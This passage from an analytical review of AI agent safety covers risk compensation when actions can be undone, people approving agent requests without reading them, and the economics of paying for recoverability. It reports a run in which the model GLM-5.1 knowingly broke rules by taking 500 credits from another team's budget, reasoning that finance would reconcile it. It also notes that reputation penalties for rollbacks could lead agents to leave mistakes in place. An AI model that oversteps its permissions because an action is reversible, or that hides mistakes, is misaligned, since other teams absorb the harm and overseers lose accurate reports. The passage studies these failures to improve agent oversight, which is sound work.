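People sometimes respond to a safety measure by taking more risks, which safety researchers call risk compensation. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) cites a 2004 paper by Hagel and Meeuwisse that linked compulsory helmets in youth ice hockey to more aggressive play. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) raises the same concern about AI agents. A system that can easily undo its mistakes may do less to avoid them. Researchers have long debated how strong risk compensation is.

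Taking more risks doesn't necessarily cancel the benefit of being able to undo mistakes. Suppose a mistake costs $100, or $10 if the agent can undo it. The company would be worse off only if mistakes became more than ten times as common. But if the undo fails one time in ten, the average mistake costs $19, and the company would be worse off with a little more than five times as many mistakes. Waghmare and Sufi add that an action can seriously harm people before anyone compensates for it. A company that counts only the cost of the repair will overestimate how much risk it can safely take.

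Some agents appear to use reversibility as an excuse for breaking rules. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found runs in which a model acknowledged that a shortcut was against the rules but took it anyway because the change was temporary or the finance department could correct it later. In one run, the model GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team's budget and wrote that finance would reconcile the transfer. Given the same blocked task, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens. To find out whether being able to undo actions makes agents take more risks, researchers would have to give the same agents the same tasks with and without an undo option.

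*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* suggests keeping a permanent record of every rollback and lowering the responsible agent's reputation score. This could backfire, because an agent that loses reputation only when it undoes a mistake has a reason to leave the mistake in place. A better rule would lower the score for the mistake itself, whether or not the agent undoes it, and lower it less if the agent reports the mistake promptly.

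The case for an undo facility still holds despite the risk of careless agents. But a company that adds one should keep checking how often its agents make mistakes, and should still block actions that would cause harm before they could be undone.

### Approval without reading

Asking a person works only if the person pays attention. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reviews older computer security research, which found that few people read or understand permission screens when installing an app, and that people tend to accept familiar-looking consent notices. Agents make requests harder to judge, because the information needed to judge an action may not be in the request. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users also have to supervise the agent while trying to do their own work.

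Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of requests for permission. In an experiment, a research company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

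An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was using these results to promote that check, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. People may well catch more in ordinary use. But *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people also approved actions they shouldn't have. Those who reviewed an agent's actions as it worked approved 40% of the requests that went beyond the task. Those who had written their own permission rules beforehand approved 67% of the out-of-scope requests that their rules sent them for review. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the rules determined which requests the second group saw.

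*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the script do anything.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that an agent can become less safe by asking for approval more often. In an invented example, a reviewer notices 80% of the harmful requests when there are 5 a day, but only 10% when there are 100. If the 5 riskiest actions account for 70% of the expected harm, asking only about those prevents 0.7 × 80% = 56% of the harm, compared with 10% if the agent asks about all 100.

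The content of the request matters too. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that each request should show whether the user could recover from the action. Users may also pay more attention when asked to approve a whole plan. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it proposes, but only 3% of individual requests. Some of that gap probably exists because people often want a different solution, not because the plan is dangerous. Still, a plan shows the irreversible steps together before the agent takes any of them.

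Approval fatigue defeats designs that rely on a person to approve every change. It strengthens the case for making routine changes easy to undo, because an agent can then make them without asking and request approval only for the few steps that nobody can reverse. Automatic checks and limited permissions can help guard the other changes. They aren't subject to fatigue, though they can also miss things.

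### Who pays for slack?

A company that makes its agents' work recoverable has to pay for backups, trial runs and people who can step in. If customers can't tell its service from a cheaper one until something goes wrong, it will lose business, and rivals can spend less on these safeguards without losing many customers. IndiGo's continued dominance after its schedule collapsed suggests that airlines face the same pressure.

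A company that saves money by cutting slack often doesn't bear all the resulting losses. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* describes developers who benefit from a fast agent while someone else bears the losses from constant rollbacks. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that users may also supervise their agents less carefully if another organisation runs the rollback system and covers the cost of their mistakes.

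Suppose a provider can spend $20 per job on backups and a trial run, which lowers the chance of a $10,000 loss by one percentage point. The expected benefit is $100, so the precaution is clearly worthwhile. But if the provider bears only 10% of any loss and its customers bear the rest, it saves just $10 and will skip the precaution. In general, it has a reason to pay only if

share of the loss it bears > cost of the precaution ÷ (reduction in risk × loss).

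Here the provider would have to bear more than 20% of the loss. Liability can raise that share, but only if customers can prove what happened and collect. If they succeed half the time, a law that makes the provider responsible for 30% of the loss leaves it bearing 15% on average, which doesn't change its decision.

Liability also fails if the provider can't pay. A firm with $1 million in assets has little more to lose from a $50 million disaster than from a $1 million one. The law could require such firms to carry insurance. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that insurance terms could also discourage careless supervision. For example, an insurer could charge less to companies that regularly test their recovery procedures, or make companies pay part of the cost of each rollback. The insurer would need good data on failures, and little exists for unfamiliar tasks.

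If a rule requires every provider to take a precaution, none can gain an advantage by skipping it. Such rules are especially useful when the harm is irreversible, such as the loss of a patient's privacy, because compensation can't undo it. But a rule that prescribes a fixed amount of slack can waste money. It would make more sense to require companies to show that they can recover from a realistic failure within a set time, and let them choose how.

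Even a good rule works only if companies expect regulators to enforce it. An airline that expects to be exempted in a crisis, as IndiGo was, has less reason to hire enough pilots beforehand. A regulator that has to grant an exemption could recover the benefit from the airline afterwards, for example by charging it what the missing pilots would have cost.

Competition is therefore a reason not to leave recoverability to each company's goodwill. Slack is still worth keeping when its benefits to everyone exceed its cost. When the benefits are smaller than the cost, cutting the slack is right, and no rule should require companies to keep it.
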